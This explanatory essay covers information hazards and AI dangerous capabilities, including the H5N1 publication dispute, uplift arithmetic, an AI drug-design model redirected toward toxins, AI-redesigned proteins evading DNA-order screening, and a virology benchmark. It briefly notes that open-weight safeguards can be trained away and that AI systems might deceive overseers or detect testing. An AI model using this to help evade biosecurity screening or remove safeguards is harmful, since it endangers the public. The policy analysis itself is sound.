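# Dangerous AI capabilities and hazardous information: what to withhold and what to release

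## How true information can do harm, and what "uplift" means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard, in *Information Hazards* (2011), as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Physicists, virologists and computer security researchers have long dealt with such hazards because much of their knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Artificial intelligence has enlarged the problem. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can supply hazardous information, explain it to a beginner and, in some fields, discover more of it. People who work on AI policy call such an ability a dangerous capability if its misuse could contribute substantially to large-scale harm. Companies, journals and governments have to decide what to release, to whom, and when.

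### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom considers only true information, because the harm done by errors and lies is mostly obvious. He sorts this information partly by the form in which people pass it on. A data hazard lies in specific details, and his examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be enough for a well-prepared developer, who can work out the rest. Learning that somebody has already built one also helps, because it shows the developer that the effort can succeed.

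An attention hazard can exist even when the idea and the details are both public. Someone who wants to do damage has many methods to choose from, and pointing out the few potent ones shortens the search. Defenders can do this by accident. Bostrom observes that if officials talk mainly about viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viruses deserve more study than conventional explosives. So "it is already on the internet" is an incomplete defence of a publication, because it addresses the worry about details but not the attention hazard.

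Secrecy can have a similar effect. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding something may infer that it is valuable and work harder to find it. Bostrom's example of clumsy suppression is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom considers the book rather dull, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom catalogues the ways information can hurt people, but he does not offer this as a case for secrecy. He says he does not estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. In his closing discussion, he allows that the best response to many information hazards is to do nothing, and that some hazards come from partial information and call for more of it. He also passes on a warning from Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote about secrecy and national security,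 that insiders owe much of their power to their access to secrets, so it is unsurprising when they see danger in publication. Even after identifying an information hazard, someone still has to weigh the information's possible harms against its benefits.

### The bird flu papers

Before AI, people might not ask whether to withhold dangerous information until a scientist had finished a whole paper and a journal was about to print it. This happened in a dispute in 2011 and 2012, after two research groups with US government funding altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. In nature, the virus had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, but it did not pass easily from one person to another. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted his group's paper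 to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his group's paper to *Science*.

US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel, for advice. The board had no legal authority over either journal (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In its first vote, in late 2011, it decided unanimously that neither paper should appear in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board wanted the journals to print the general findings and cut the details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. In Bostrom's vocabulary, it proposed to release the idea and withhold the data. Health officials needed the idea because nobody had known until then whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals.

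Redaction, however, required a way to get the missing details to researchers and health officials who legitimately needed them. Both journals had agreed in principle to redact if the US government set up such a system, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. By March 2012 there was still no system. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 briefing for US legislators, describes the obstacles. One was an international agreement that links access to flu virus samples with a share in the benefits of research on them. Countries that felt shut out of the results might stop sending samples. Experts whom the World Health Organization convened in February 2012 foresaw this problem and recommended publishing in full.

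In March the board met again, this time with revised manuscripts and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's after further revision. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records the reasons on both sides. The majority held that the data were not "immediately enabling", that they could help health authorities watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that withholding them could damage the international cooperation that flu preparedness depends on. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted the benefit, because they thought existing surveillance was ill-equipped to catch a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread.

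The US National Institutes of Health endorsed the new advice in April. Meanwhile, the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*, according to *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, a news report from the infectious-disease research centre CIDRAP. Both papers were eventually published. *Nature*'s editors concluded that they would not consider redacting key details from any future paper or limiting access to chosen readers. The US government's funding agency had learned of the dual-use results only when the manuscripts went to the journals, so the government moved scrutiny earlier. Under the policies that Epstein reviews, it takes place when an agency decides whether to fund an experiment.

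### Where AI adds decisions

The board could read both papers in full before it voted, but nobody can read in advance everything a language model might output. The model's developer has to decide about hazardous information at several points.

Only some AI abilities cause this concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) singles out two that bear directly on hazardous information. AI systems can find software flaws and write malicious code, and they can give detailed help with steps towards biological and chemical weapons, including advice on why a laboratory procedure has failed. The report also covers AI-made material for fraud and manipulation, and abilities that might one day let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its overseers or recognising when it is being tested. The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks, where criminals and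 state-linked groups already use AI, than for biology, where several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices towards a weapon.

A developer first decides what to include in the training data, the text and other material from which a model learns. Some developers leave out material on pathogens. They then decide who may have the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. They also decide which answers the model will give, using trained refusals and filters on what goes in and what comes out. These decisions have to cover hundreds of millions of users, each of whom can rephrase a question. If the model discovers something hazardous, its developer has to handle that too. *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic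 and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that each had discovered weaknesses in cryptography now in use on the internet. Developers must also decide how much to publish about their safety tests. A detailed account of how well a model helps with weapons work informs regulators and the public, but it also helps an adversary choose a model. Bengio and colleagues note that developers publish such results in varying detail and sometimes withhold them.

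Releasing a model's weights is the hardest of these decisions to undo. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights and lets people use the model through an application or a programming interface. A company can also choose something in between, such as letting customers train a closed model further on their own examples. Open weights let researchers study the model, small organisations adapt it (to a minority language, say), and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But they also let a malicious user train the safeguards away, out of the developer's sight. When somebody finds a hole in a closed model's safeguards, the company can fix it for every user at once, whereas copies of an open-weight model stay as they are unless their owners update them.

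Bengio and colleagues report that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. If that lag holds, a safeguard on a closed model delays public access to an ability by some months, unless the makers of open-weight models also withhold that ability.

### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

How much withholding an answer matters depends on what the person could do without it. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. Their performance with those other tools, usually just the internet, is the baseline. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety tests have paid too much attention to whether a model ever produces dangerous text and too little to whether people can do more harm with it. They recommend comparing people with ordinary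 tools, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. Without testing the AI system alone, researchers cannot distinguish a person the model has helped from one who just copies its complete answer.

Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, U, which is performance with the AI system divided by performance without it. If 5 beginners in 100 complete a task using the internet and 15 in 100 complete it using a model, U is 3. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite, and they treat that as a sign that the system has turned an incapable person into a possible threat. The ratio is a poor guide to the amount of harm, because estimating harm requires the difference between the two chances of success. A model that raises someone's chance from one in a million to five in a million has a U of 5, and so does a model that raises it from 10% to 50%.

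Measuring either quantity is difficult because it would be unethical to ask volunteers to build weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that running such a study, or publishing its results, could breach weapons treaties or national security law. Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, which are harmless procedures that require similar skills. The results are useful only to the extent that these tasks resemble the real ones, and Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to test that resemblance before relying on it. They also want trials large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They find that most existing studies are too small. Trials with novices in biology have had mixed results.

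Marginal risk applies the same comparison to a release, measuring the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The concept is useful because it stops people from blaming a new model for what any library makes possible. Its weakness is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raise some risk by 10%, each increase looks tolerable, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. Bengio and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, similarly reject the excuse that another group would soon have published the same research, since every group can say so. They ask researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to adopt.

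### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher discovers a flaw in software that many hospitals run. Over the next year, criminals will make 200 attempts to break in. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success if the researcher stays silent and a 4% chance if the researcher publishes. Each success does $10 million of damage.

The added harm from publishing is the number of attempts times the rise in the chance of success times the damage per success, or 200 × 0.03 × $10 million = $60 million. But hospitals read the publication too. Without repairs, the year's damage after publication would be 200 × 0.04 × $10 million = $80 million. If half of the hospitals repair the flaw promptly, they avert $40 million of that damage, so publishing causes a net loss of $20 million.

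The sign of the answer changes with the circumstances. In the table, a plus in the last column means that publication does net harm.

| Situation | Chance if silent | Chance if published | Added harm | Share repaired | Harm averted | Net effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 4% | $60m | 50% | $40m | +$20m |
| Most details already public | 3% | 4% | $20m | 50% | $40m | −$20m |
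| Even odds that criminals find the flaw themselves | 2.5% | 4% | $30m | 50% | $40m | −$10m |
| Repair is easy | 1% | 4% | $60m | 90% | $72m | −$12m |
| Repair is very hard | 1% | 4% | $60m | 10% | $8m | +$52m |

In these rows, publication reduces harm when the share of hospitals that make the repair exceeds 1 − 1/U, where U is the uplift ratio, here the chance of success with publication divided by the chance without it. In the starting case U is 4, so more than 75% of the hospitals would have to make the repair. If most of the details are already public, U is only 1.33, and anything above 25% is enough. If criminals had no chance without the publication, U is infinite, and even complete repair would only break even.

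The rule does not include the number of attempts or the size of the damage. As long as publication leaves the number of attempts unchanged, these affect how much good or harm publication does, but not whether it does more good than harm. Publication often does change the number of attempts, however, because of the attention hazard. If publicity doubles the attempts from 200 to 400, the damage before repairs is $160 million, compared with $20 million under silence, and the share that must make the repair for publication to break even rises to 87.5%.

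Besides staying silent or publishing, the researcher can also use coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can repair the flaw before telling the public. If 90% of the hospitals install a repair before criminals learn of the flaw, the year's expected damage falls from $20 million to $2 million.

The example overstates the benefit of publication in one respect. In the second and third rows, criminals have other ways to learn about the flaw, but hospitals are assumed to have none. If some hospitals would have learned of it anyway, publication doesn't help them and averts less harm. The example also leaves out what open research contributes outside security, which makes publication look worse than it is. Shevlane and Dafoe leave this out of their own analysis too, so they offer the analysis as one input to a decision.

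The NSABB's 12-to-6 vote fits the same arithmetic. The majority thought Fouchier's paper would raise an attacker's chances very little and help defenders somewhat. The minority thought it would raise those chances a good deal and help defenders little in the near term. The Congressional Research Service observed that experts had no universally accepted way to determine these probabilities. Because the possible damage is a pandemic, a small disagreement about them is enough to reverse the decision.

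### Which weaknesses people can repair

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute about GPT-2, an early language model. In 2019 its developer, OpenAI, held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics borrowed two arguments from computer security, that attackers will get the knowledge regardless and that defenders need it. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these arguments work for software because of particular features of it. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and an automatic update delivers it. Flaws are also fairly easy to find, so an attacker may well find the same one independently.

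Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that offices and hotels use, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks in each building. For some viruses, every attempt to develop a vaccine has failed. Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a government build a bomb but doesn't help anyone protect themselves from one. Publication favours the attacker when defences are this slow or this poor.

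Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a release most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it. Which attackers these are depends on what is released. A scientific insight helps strong research groups that had come close to finding it, working code helps weaker groups, and a trained model helps people who could not have paid for the training.

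They tentatively argue against automatic openness in AI research. They expect publication to harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security, because the misuse of AI tends to exploit social habits. For example, criminals have already used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. People identify one another by voice, and a software update cannot change that habit. Programs that detect AI-made speech or text offer some defence, but an attacker can train a system to evade them, and screening every call would be expensive and intrusive.

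That argument dates from a time when the worry was fake text and fake voices. AI systems have since become good at finding flaws in software, where repair is easiest. In one competition, a system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs. Bengio and colleagues still consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. On Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, much depends on whether owners install repairs faster than other people find the same flaws with the same tools. As the tools spread, other people become more likely to find a flaw independently, so keeping it secret protects less. In software, that is a reason to disclose the flaw quickly to whoever can write the patch. Where no repair exists, easier discovery makes publication less harmful, but publication still doesn't improve security.

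## Molecules and proteins designed with AI: two studies that held back details

The plan to redact the bird flu papers lacked a system for passing the details to the people who needed them. Two later groups of researchers also had to decide what to publish after using AI to design hazardous molecules and proteins on a computer. Both published their findings but withheld the designs. The first group, in 2022, could only warn of the weakness it described, because no fix was ready. The second, led by Microsoft, worked confidentially on a fix for ten months and later endowed a nonprofit organisation to decide who may see the withheld material.

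### A warning from a drug company

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses AI to search for new medicines. Its software proposes molecules, predicts their properties and normally avoids toxic ones. A biennial arms control conference in Switzerland invited the company to speak about how people might misuse such tools. The company's researchers had worked with computers and AI for decades without considering misuse, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). To prepare the talk, they had the software look for toxic molecules instead.

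In less than six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that met the criteria, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Some were known chemical warfare agents. Others were unfamiliar, and the software predicted that some of these would be even more toxic. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company described the exercise in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a commentary they wrote with two specialists in dual-use research, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022.

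In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins describes months of negotiation over how much to print. The group had tried to share few details without being too vague to be useful, and the journal and its reviewers then asked it to redact much of what it had included. The group never released the molecules. Ekins says people emailed the company to ask for them, and that the company would never share them.

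The redactions offered only limited protection, because the group had used datasets and software that anyone can get. A skilled chemist who knew that the exercise was possible could repeat it. Withholding the list mainly kept it from people who could not repeat the work. The group published the general idea deliberately. Ekins thought that somebody could already misuse the available data, software and computers this way, while drug companies were under pressure to make and test whatever their AI proposed, perhaps without asking whether they should.

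Urbina and colleagues therefore addressed their warning to their own field. As King's College London reports, they wanted scientific conferences to discuss misuse and universities to teach computing students about it. They proposed a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. They also suggested that researchers offer their models through a controlled online interface and supply code and data only on request, which would have made vetted access a normal way to publish in the field.

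The warning reached a far wider audience. The journal released the commentary early by mistake, before the group had prepared for the press, and then made it free to read for a month to make up for the error. Russia had just invaded Ukraine, and Ekins believes the commentary would have drawn less attention at another time. A group that publishes a warning can choose which details to print but has little control over the attention hazard.

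### A proposed molecule is not a made one

Many commentators questioned the value of the exercise, since nobody had made any of the molecules. Ekins replies that the software had rediscovered a known nerve agent and close relatives of it. The company took this as validation and stopped there. He concedes that the work was "incredibly preliminary" and that the company had not checked whether some of the other molecules could be synthesised.

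The rediscovery is good evidence that such a search can find lethal compounds, but it gives an attacker little because those compounds were already known to be lethal. The unfamiliar molecules might give an attacker more, but the only evidence that they are toxic is the software's own prediction. The company could not have strengthened that evidence much without making and testing likely chemical weapons. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, draws the narrower conclusion that the exercise demonstrated how easily someone can redirect a drug-discovery model towards harm but left open whether the particular molecules are toxic.

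A second objection is that AI-designed weapons would add little to the existing danger. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough of them. If an attacker's main difficulty is producing a known agent, a longer list of candidates provides almost no help. Urbina and colleagues were worried instead about the many companies that synthesise chemicals to order, which they wrote face "few if any checks" that would stop a customer from ordering a new and extremely toxic compound. On that view, new designs matter because a supplier may not recognise them. Who is right then depends more on what suppliers check before they fill an order than on what the software can propose.

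### A flaw in the screening of DNA orders

Cells build proteins from instructions in DNA, so a scientist who has designed a protein on a computer usually begins by ordering the matching DNA from a supplier. The supplier checks the customer and runs the order through software that looks for similarities to known hazards. More than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that develops common practices for this screening.

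In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and eleven colleagues reported in *Science* that freely available AI software could redesign hazardous proteins so that screening software did not reliably flag them. Microsoft calls the work the Paraphrase Project. It began two years earlier, when Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, wanted an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz dates the first internal report, on a single toxin, to 27 October 2023.

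According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the two men worked with the chief executives and chief scientists of two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, which tested the designs against their own screening. They then showed the report to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. One was Greg McKelvey, a US government biosecurity official. In The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), Horvitz recalls that McKelvey told the two men at the workshop that they probably didn't want to distribute the paper.

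The team then followed the software security practice of coordinated disclosure. It assembled a small emergency response group of suppliers, makers of screening software and biosecurity specialists. Four members described the work in a Microsoft Research podcast, where Wittmann said that all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. That fix dealt with redesigned versions of one toxin, so the group tested it more broadly on 72 hazardous proteins and more than 75,000 redesigned variants of them. Around July 2024, the group told the rest of the industry consortium about the flaw and the fix together. James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the consortium, said members were grateful that the group had kept the matter quiet until it knew what to do.

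Before the repair, some of the screening tools flagged hardly any of the variants that seemed most likely to work. Afterwards, the tools caught almost all of the potentially hazardous ones, according to The Tech, though WBHM notes that they still missed a small fraction. Both results depend on computer predictions of which variants would work, because the team did not make any of them.

### Testing the designs with harmless proteins

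The objection to the drug company's exercise therefore applied to Microsoft's as well. Natalio Krasnogor, a professor of computing science and synthetic biology at Newcastle University, took the risk seriously but pointed out that turning a generated sequence into a useful quantity of working toxin requires expertise, equipment, time and money. He said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes* that some of the designs might be too difficult to produce. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, wanted the designs checked in laboratory tests, but warned that treaties against biological weapons might prohibit such tests.

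Protein researchers had a way round this problem that the drug company did not. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) redesigned harmless proteins as stand-ins for hazardous ones and tested the results in a laboratory. The redesigned proteins had predicted structures similar to the originals but did not necessarily keep their activity. The design software could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and escaped the screening. Checking the designs also took considerable time, skill and money. The study is the best evidence that the flaw was less serious than it first appeared, and three of the researchers who worked on it, including Horvitz and Diggans, had also worked on the Paraphrase study that first reported the flaw.

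That evidence is ageing, however. In another version of the abstract, Ikonomova and colleagues limit their conclusion to design models in common use in early 2024. Diggans has said he would like somebody to repeat the Paraphrase study every six months, because the tools it used were already two years old when the paper came out. Researchers have run separate trials to study how much hands-on skill a beginner would need.

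### Deciding what to print

The team spent much longer deciding what to disclose than repairing the software. According to Wittmann, they had written a paper within a month of finding the flaw and extended it within another two, then spent eighteen months to two years deciding what to include. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted full disclosure so that other people could reproduce the work and build defences, while others thought the possible consequences were too severe for the team to share such information at all.

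*Science* rejected the first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, according to The Tech. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team was trying to prevent people with bad intentions from replicating it. The reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the team had left out. *Nature* had ruled out redaction after the bird flu dispute, but *Science* agreed to publish the paper with part of the evidence held elsewhere. Horvitz believes no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

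The team sorted its material by marginal risk, meaning the risk that releasing it would add to what the public design tools already posed. Jake Beal, who worked on the screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, argued that there was no point in withholding details from people who could repeat the experiment within hours, and no reason to give them to people who could not. This comparison let the team release more than it had expected, and the published paper restored a lot of information that a December 2024 preprint had left out.

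What remained went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and one of the paper's authors, told Microsoft Research that there are three tiers:

| Withheld material | How much the team thought it might help a malicious user |
|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | Perhaps a little, by saving the work of generating them |
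| The sequences, with a record of which ones the screening flagged | Quite a bit more |
| The complete software used in the study | Potentially a great deal, because it is ready to run |

A researcher who wants any of the withheld material gives IBBIS a name, an affiliation and an intended use, and an expert committee reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that the rules allow material to be declassified once the risk has subsided, and everything to be transferred to another trusted organisation if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft endowed the programme so that it could run indefinitely. Alexanian wants most requests to succeed. The committee's criteria are meant mainly to rule out the few people who shouldn't have the material, and rejected applicants receive the reasons and can contest them.

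### With and without a repair

Unlike the researcher in the hospital example, Urbina and colleagues had no fix to distribute, and no single supplier could have solved the problem after a private warning. So publishing makes sense as a security measure only if the commentary hardly improved an attacker's chances, or if it led companies and governments to build protections later. Ekins relies on the first justification when he says that the data and tools were already public, and the group's recommendations were meant to bring about those protections. David Relman, a researcher at Stanford University, called their message simply a warning.

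The Paraphrase team was in a much better position. A few organisations maintained the faulty software, and all of them wanted to repair it and could do so in days. Telling them first did the public almost no harm, because customers of DNA suppliers could not have protected themselves in the meantime.

Even so, the repair protects people only where suppliers use it. Microsoft observed in *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) that most screening of DNA orders was still voluntary and that standards differed between suppliers. A customer refused by one supplier may find another that checks less carefully. Microsoft supported a US Senate bill, introduced earlier that year by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, that would require screening and give the government means to enforce it. Existing US requirements covered only federally funded research.

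It is hard to know how many people would try to exploit such a gap. Diggans told WBHM that Twist had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and that the number of people seeking to misuse the technology may be close to zero. The figure is reassuring about ordinary attempts, but it includes only orders that made somebody suspicious, so it is little evidence about designs the software would have passed.

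### What readers lose

Scientists who read an ordinary paper can repeat the work, find mistakes in it or extend it. Withholding details makes some of this impossible, and the two studies differ in what readers can no longer do. Anyone with the right skills can still check the main claim of Urbina and colleagues, that a drug-discovery model is easy to redirect, because the components needed are public. But readers cannot check the individual molecules, so they cannot tell whether the unfamiliar ones are plausible poisons or errors in the software's predictions. The critics and the company disagree on this point.

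Readers of the published Paraphrase study can see how the screening tools performed overall, but they can't examine the designs that got through. Somebody writing new screening software would want those designs because they show where current tools fail. Withholding details can also make a warning less persuasive. Alexanian said that protein designers who had read earlier papers on AI and biosecurity, which often contained little data, found this one much more convincing because it included measurements.

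Vetted access partly solves this. An approved researcher can rerun the analysis, look for mistakes and build a better tool, which nobody could do with the molecules from 2022. Vetted access is less useful for settling a public dispute. If a researcher concluded that the reported detection rates were wrong, the non-disclosure terms might prevent them from publishing the evidence, and other readers would have to choose between two groups without seeing either one's data. The researcher would also have to request access from an organisation that employs one of the paper's authors and runs the programme with funding from Microsoft. The review committee and the right to contest a refusal reduce this problem, but a committee with no ties to the authors would reduce it further.

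Alfonso Valencia, the director of life sciences at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, had a different objection to the secrecy. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity* (2025), he said the team's reluctance to release its software, for fear that others would develop countermeasures, was further evidence that this kind of safeguard is weak. He is right that the repair is temporary, and the team agrees. Alexanian expects the screening tools to need further changes as AI learns to design proteins that resemble nothing in nature. But a temporary safeguard can still be worth protecting. Withholding the code forces an attacker to take time rebuilding it, and its makers can use that time to improve the screening. The benefit is smallest against skilled attackers, who could assemble the same public tools themselves.

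Other organisations have since adopted or recommended similar controls. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit working on nuclear and biological risks, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which drew on interviews with more than 20 experts. It recommends matching the restrictions on each tool to the tool's risk and balancing security against fair access. Any scheme that asks for an affiliation is hard to make fair, because a capable researcher at a little-known institution has more to explain than one at Stanford. IBBIS accepts a good explanation in place of an affiliation, but someone still has to judge whether the explanation is good enough.

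CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, plans tiered access for its own AI platform and will use the same system to protect patients' clinical data and licensed material. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that in February 2026 more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on some of the pathogen data used to train biological models. Their proposal would restrict hazardous data before anyone trains a model on it, whereas the Paraphrase team restricted access only after it had a result to protect.

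## The Virology Capabilities Test: publishing the score and keeping the questions

To test whether an AI model has dangerous knowledge, researchers must write some of that knowledge down as questions with correct answers. They must then decide whether to release the questions and the scores. In April 2025, Götting and colleagues published results from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a test of practical virology on which leading models outscored most specialists. They did not release the full set of questions.

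### Troubleshooting in the laboratory

The test comes mainly from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It covers troubleshooting experiments, much of which virologists learn by doing and seldom write down. *Biological weapons development*, a TakeOverBench web page that tracks scores on the test, says a typical question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions concern methods with dual-use potential but leave out overtly hazardous material.

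The organisers developed the original version's 322 questions with 57 virologists. Many came from obscure problems the virologists had met in their own experiments, as Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott explain in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark*, virologists with doctoral-level training wrote and checked the questions, and the organisers wanted ones that a web search would not answer.

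To get a human baseline, the organisers gave each expert questions from that person's own sub-field, leaving out any the expert had helped to write or review. The experts averaged 22.1% with internet access, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%, according to the announcement *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Because the experts had answered different questions, the organisers also compared o3 with each expert on that expert's own set, and o3 outscored 94% of the experts.

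Strict marking helps explain why specialists averaged only 22.1%. In the format that SecureBio recommends, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone who judges six statements independently, with a 78% chance of being right about each, has a 0.78⁶, or about 22%, chance of getting all six right. With a 90% chance on each statement, that rises to 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A model can therefore score more than twice as high as a specialist without knowing twice as much.

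### Scores in 2026

SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before its release, and found that it outscored every expert who had taken the test. Among the models SecureBio had evaluated, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. A later OpenAI model also outscored every expert, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Anthropic runs the test on its own models, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for open-weight models, including the company's own, Beam.

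| Model | Date | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Published April 2025 | 43.8% | The test's organisers |
| GPT-5.5 | Tested April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5 | System card 9 June 2026 | 59% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Limited release 26 June 2026 | About 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5 | System card 24 July 2026 | 55% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | System card by 1 September 2026 | 58% | Anthropic |
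| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Published November 2026 | 56.4% | Reflection AI |
| Beam (open-weight) | Published November 2026 | 52% | Reflection AI |

Small gaps in this table mean little. Anthropic recently changed how it runs the test, which reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Under the old method, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. The open-weight scores are even harder to compare with the others, because Reflection AI tested those models on only the 107 questions without images in a revised version that SecureBio issued in July 2026. Even so, models that anyone can download now score more than twice as high as experts, who scored 21.1% on the same questions.

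The scores also measure what a model knows, which may be more than an ordinary user can get from it. SecureBio tested both OpenAI models with the company's biological content filters switched off, and Anthropic got several of its biology scores from a version of its model without safeguards, since a refusal would otherwise look like a lack of knowledge.

### Why the questions stay private

One reason to keep the questions secret is that they may be hazardous. A single question probably does little harm, and Hendrycks and Hiscott printed one as an example. The full set, with its answers, would give readers practical advice that is hard to find by searching. In Bostrom's terms it is a data hazard, though a mild one, because the organisers left out the most dangerous material.

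Keeping the questions secret also helps keep the test accurate. Developers train models on text from the web, so a model may memorise questions and answers published there. Its score would then rise even if it were no better at unfamiliar problems, and the test would exaggerate the danger. Published tests of mathematics or history can be distorted in the same way, although nobody considers their questions hazardous.

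The two reasons lead to different rules about who may have the questions. AI companies are suitable recipients if the worry is misuse, because they need to test their models and can keep the material secure. But they also train the models, so they are the recipients to be most careful about if the worry is leakage into training data. The organisers accept that risk. TakeOverBench quotes an Anthropic document describing the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body. Replacing old questions with new ones would deal with leakage but not with misuse, because a retired question still contains the same advice.

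Keeping the questions secret makes the test harder to criticise. Specialists average 22% in their own fields, so a sceptic may reasonably wonder whether some of the official answers are open to dispute. The organisers' peer review offers some protection against bad answers, but only people with access to the questions can check how well it worked.

### A warning that attackers can read

Publishing the scores had at least one direct benefit. The Center for AI Safety reports that xAI added safeguards to its models as a result of the paper. The organisers also used the scores to argue for testing models before release, because models already on the market had overtaken the experts many months before anyone tested for this.

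But the scores also create an attention hazard. Someone who assumed chatbots were useless for virology learns otherwise, and can use the ranking to choose which model to try first. A ranking based on answers that experts have checked is most useful to the people with the least knowledge, because although anyone can compare several models' replies, a beginner cannot easily tell good advice from bad. The ranking became less useful to them as more models outscored the experts, because an attacker no longer needs to find the best one.

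Refusal rates may now be more sensitive to publish than capability scores. Reflection AI compared how often 13 open-weight models refused high-risk biology requests. Three refused more than 60% of them, and the other ten refused less than 36%. Publishing the results by model name puts pressure on the developers whose models refuse least, but it also identifies those models to people who might misuse them. The added risk is limited, since a skilled user can remove an open-weight model's refusals anyway.

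### Christiano's case for sharing

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a general case for publishing such evidence in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tested whether models were becoming capable enough to cause a catastrophe. His main concern was that AI systems might escape human control, and he did not discuss people misusing them to make weapons.

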